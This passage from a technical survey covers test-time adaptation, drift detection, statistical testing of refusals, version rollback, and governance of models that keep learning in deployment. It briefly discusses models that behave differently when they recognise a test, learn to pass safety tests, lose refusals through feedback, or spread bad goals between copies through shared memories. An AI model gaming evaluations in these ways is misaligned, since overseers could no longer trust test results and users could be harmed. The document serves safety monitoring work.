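Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, detect changes in the model's entropy by betting on them. Before deployment, their method (POEM) records the entropies of the source model's predictions on ordinary inputs. In use, it gives each new entropy a rank u between 0 and 1 among the recorded ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks average one half. The system starts with one unit of play money and, after each input, multiplies it by

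> 1 + ε(u − 0.5)

The system chooses the bet ε, which lies between −2 and 2, using only earlier ranks. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. But if every new entropy ranks at 0.9 and ε stays at 1, each bet multiplies the money by 1.4, and the total passes 20 after nine inputs.

POEM also uses the bets to adapt the model. Tent always lowers entropy, but POEM moves the entropies towards their original distribution, so it barely changes a model whose inputs haven't shifted. On severely corrupted ImageNet pictures, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA raised it to 64.1%.

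Entropy can change without a loss of accuracy. Bar and colleagues note that a change in the mix of classes could set off their test and cause unnecessary adaptation. For an assistant, it is worse if the test misses a harmful change. A model that used to refuse harmful requests confidently and now answers them just as confidently could have the same entropies as before. POEM also trains the model until its entropies look normal, so a test that detects no shift after adaptation is little evidence that the answers are right.

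### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate accuracy directly. For each batch, they run the adapted model ten more times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of its internal activations. The share of these runs that disagree with the full model's predictions is their estimate of its error rate. They prove that this estimate matches the true error rate on average if the model's confidence is accurate and the dropout runs behave like independently trained models.

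A collapsing model breaks the first condition, because it agrees with itself while being wrong. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by

> (E / E_max)⁻³

where E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and E_max is its highest possible value. When predictions are spread evenly over the classes, the factor is 1. When E falls to half its maximum, the factor is 8, so a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%.

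AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points on three sets of corrupted images with changing conditions. When Tent failed on one of these sets, an estimate based on the model's own confidence was off by 58 points, while AETTA's was off by 6.

Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the source model. Their rule resets the model if the last five estimates are lower than the five before, or if estimated accuracy drops below a floor such as 20%. Averaged over six adaptation methods, this raised accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 points for resetting whenever the type of corruption changed. But nearly all of the gain came from Tent and EATA, which had been failing. The resets lowered the accuracy of SAR, RoTTA and a third stable method by 5 to 6 points each, because they discarded useful adaptation. Adaptive resets can also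 outperform periodic ones, which are a strong accuracy baseline. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), adaptive resets averaged 38.3% accuracy, and the best fixed schedule averaged 35.9%.

AETTA's correction would not work for refusals, because it treats uneven predictions as a sign of failure. If a healthy assistant refuses 1% of its traffic, the entropy E is about 8% of its maximum and the correction factor is about 1,900. Even a disagreement of 0.1% would then give an impossible estimated error of 190%.

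### How long recovery can take

If an alarm goes off soon after a shift, the model may be failing or may simply need more time. Zhou and colleagues analyse how much time it needs. They define *recovery complexity* as the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess error is below a target ε with high probability, and stays there. When the proxy loss is well aligned with the true loss, this number grows roughly in proportion to

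> C / (B α² ε)

where B is the batch size, α is the strength of the alignment, and C measures how strongly neighbouring inputs are related. C is 1 for independent inputs. If the dependence between inputs falls by a factor of four with each step, C is 5, and a batch of 64 is worth only about 13 independent inputs.

The main result is a pair of nearly matching bounds. A simple method that takes one gradient step per batch recovers at about this rate, and no method that uses only noisy proxy gradients can do much better in the worst case. A more sophisticated algorithm would therefore help little without better feedback or stronger assumptions.

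Zhou and colleagues extend this to whole streams, which they call *learnable* if the model misses its target on no more than a chosen share of steps. For a stream of T steps with K shifts, a recovery time of τ and a failure probability of δ after recovery, that share is at most

> δ + (K + 1)τ / T

With 10,000 steps, nine shifts, a recovery time of 200 steps and δ = 5%, the limit is 25%. With 49 shifts, the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

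In this theory, excess error means error beyond that of the nearby model with the lowest proxy loss. If that model answers harmful requests, an assistant can recover completely by this measure and still answer them.

### Why average error misses lost refusals

If 0.1% of requests are harmful and an assistant refuses all of them, adaptation that removes every refusal would raise the assistant's error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The 5-point tolerance in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments is 50 times as large.

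A smaller tolerance would not solve the problem, because an operator would need correct labels for more than 100,000 randomly chosen requests to have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has risen from 2% to 2.1%. Restricting the alarm to requests that a guardrail flags would make each lost refusal raise the measured error rate by much more, but the alarm would not cover any harmful request that the guardrail misses.

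### Testing refusals directly

The operator can test the model without waiting for harmful requests to arrive, by keeping a set of them out of adaptation and sending them to the model after each update. If the model fails on a share f of such requests, the chance that it passes all of 300 randomly chosen ones is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 1%. So if the model passes all 300, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 1%.

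| Independent prompts, no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Splitting the set makes the result much weaker. If 300 prompts cover 23 languages, each language gets about 13, and the model could still be answering a fifth of harmful requests in one of them. Rewordings of the same request also add less information than new requests, because the model tends to treat them alike. In the worst case, 300 prompts that reword 50 requests give no more information than 50 prompts.

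Breaking scores down by behaviour matters because an overall score can hide harmful changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change.

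Most models already fail on some harmful prompts, so the useful comparison is between versions of a model. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from refusing to answering. A change may be an improvement, so this measure only identifies requests for a person to inspect. It also misses cases where both versions answer but the newer answer is more harmful.

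Random variation can also look like drift. Kaplan therefore first compares two samples from the same model, and cites an earlier study in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively.

Test settings can hide a change in behaviour. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked normal even when three quarters of the medical advice in its training was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who sometimes turns reasoning off to save money would need to test the model with reasoning on and off.

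#### How a test set goes stale

A fixed test set becomes outdated as attackers find new wordings and users bring new languages. Piet and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector missed more jailbreaks over the months when it wasn't retrained, so a test set from the first month would have overstated its later performance. *RADE* recommends running a new test set, drawn from the changed conditions, alongside the permanent one. The right responses can also change, as when the pharmacy chain starts allowing dosage questions.

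Testing can make the test set less reliable. If the test prompts enter the stream, the model may adapt to them, so the operator should test a separate copy with updates switched off. Prompts that the operator replays during training can't serve as independent tests either. A model with a failure rate of 1% gets through a 300-prompt test without a failure about 5% of the time, so an operator who requires a perfect score and tests 100 updates with that failure rate will accept about five.

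A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan could not rule this out but found no sign of it, since the most test-like prompts showed as much drift as the others.

Some checks examine the model's internals instead. *RAS* (2026) measures how closely a changed model's internal representation of refusal still matches that of an aligned reference model. This takes little compute and can help choose which versions need full testing. Like the check on frozen probes, it needs no new labels, but a model can still recognize harm internally after it has stopped refusing.

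### Keeping versions and rolling back

An operator can test each update before users are exposed to it:

1. Copy the current version and let the copy adapt to recent inputs, while users stay on the current version.
2. Stop the updates and test the copy on harmful requests, on harmless requests that look harmful, and on ordinary tasks.
3. If the harmful-answer rate, over-refusal and accuracy are all within limits set in advance, save the copy as a new version and switch users to it.
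4. Otherwise, discard the copy.

The test needs enough prompts to make the limits reliable. With too few, a bad update can pass by luck, as some of Sandoval and Topcu's repaired probes probably did.

This procedure gives up some of the speed that makes test-time adaptation attractive. With one test a day, a repair for Yoruba reaches users a day late, and the process starts to resemble frequent retraining. The procedure also doesn't suit episodic adaptation, which leaves no new version to test, so the operator has to run the harmful prompts with adaptation switched on. A test of the unadapted model would have missed the weaker refusals that Antonelli and colleagues found.

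An operator who discovers damage later can restore an earlier version of the model. The most recent version may already be damaged, because alarms go off some time after damage begins. If the damage persisted once it appeared, the operator can find the last good version by binary search, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions.

A rollback has to restore everything that adaptation changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also arise in the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop or the refusal policy. For example, if an operator restored TIM's adapter but kept its stored requests, the model could relearn the same mistake from a falsely detected request. Logging the inputs behind each update helps operators find such requests. Like a reset, a rollback also discards useful adaptation, and it can't take back harmful answers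 users have already received.

### Can an evaluation cover a model that keeps learning?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing depends on a model's weights staying fixed after release. A government institute tests a model before release, and its report stays valid because users get the same model. If the weights keep changing, the report no longer describes the model people are using.

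The Initiative's example is a coding assistant that learns from its users. Developers often object when it refuses a security question, and most of them have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, even if nobody attacks it. It may also pick up knowledge of how to exploit software from legitimate security researchers. Continuous testing does not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

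*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Safety measures are currently the last thing to shape a model before release, but they lose that advantage if the model keeps learning in use. Tests before release may also be unable to reproduce the memories a model builds up over months of work. Evaluating the model regularly after release would help, but would be expensive.

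The Initiative treats stored text as a minor problem because an operator can delete a harmful document but doesn't know how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The forum post also prefers text, because people can read it, but warns that bad goals could spread between copies of a model through shared memories. The Initiative seems to overstate the difference between text and weights when the operator keeps earlier versions of the weights, since restoring them doesn't require finding the harmful pattern.

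Both also acknowledge that learning during use has benefits. The Initiative notes that a frozen assistant doesn't know about new software libraries and repeats mistakes its users have corrected many times. The forum post predicts that developers could correct misbehaviour soon after it appears, and that readable memories would give monitors more to inspect. But it cautions that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach aligned behaviour as well.

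The proposals from the Initiative and the forum post overlap with the version procedure. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs a new evaluation, logging what it has learned, and separating stable safety components from parts that learn. The forum post suggests withholding an update until a monitor approves the output it is based on, and predicts that companies will release tested snapshots of a model that keeps learning internally. The Initiative concedes that none of its proposals is fully developed. In January 2026 it judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, which leaves some time to develop the proposals.
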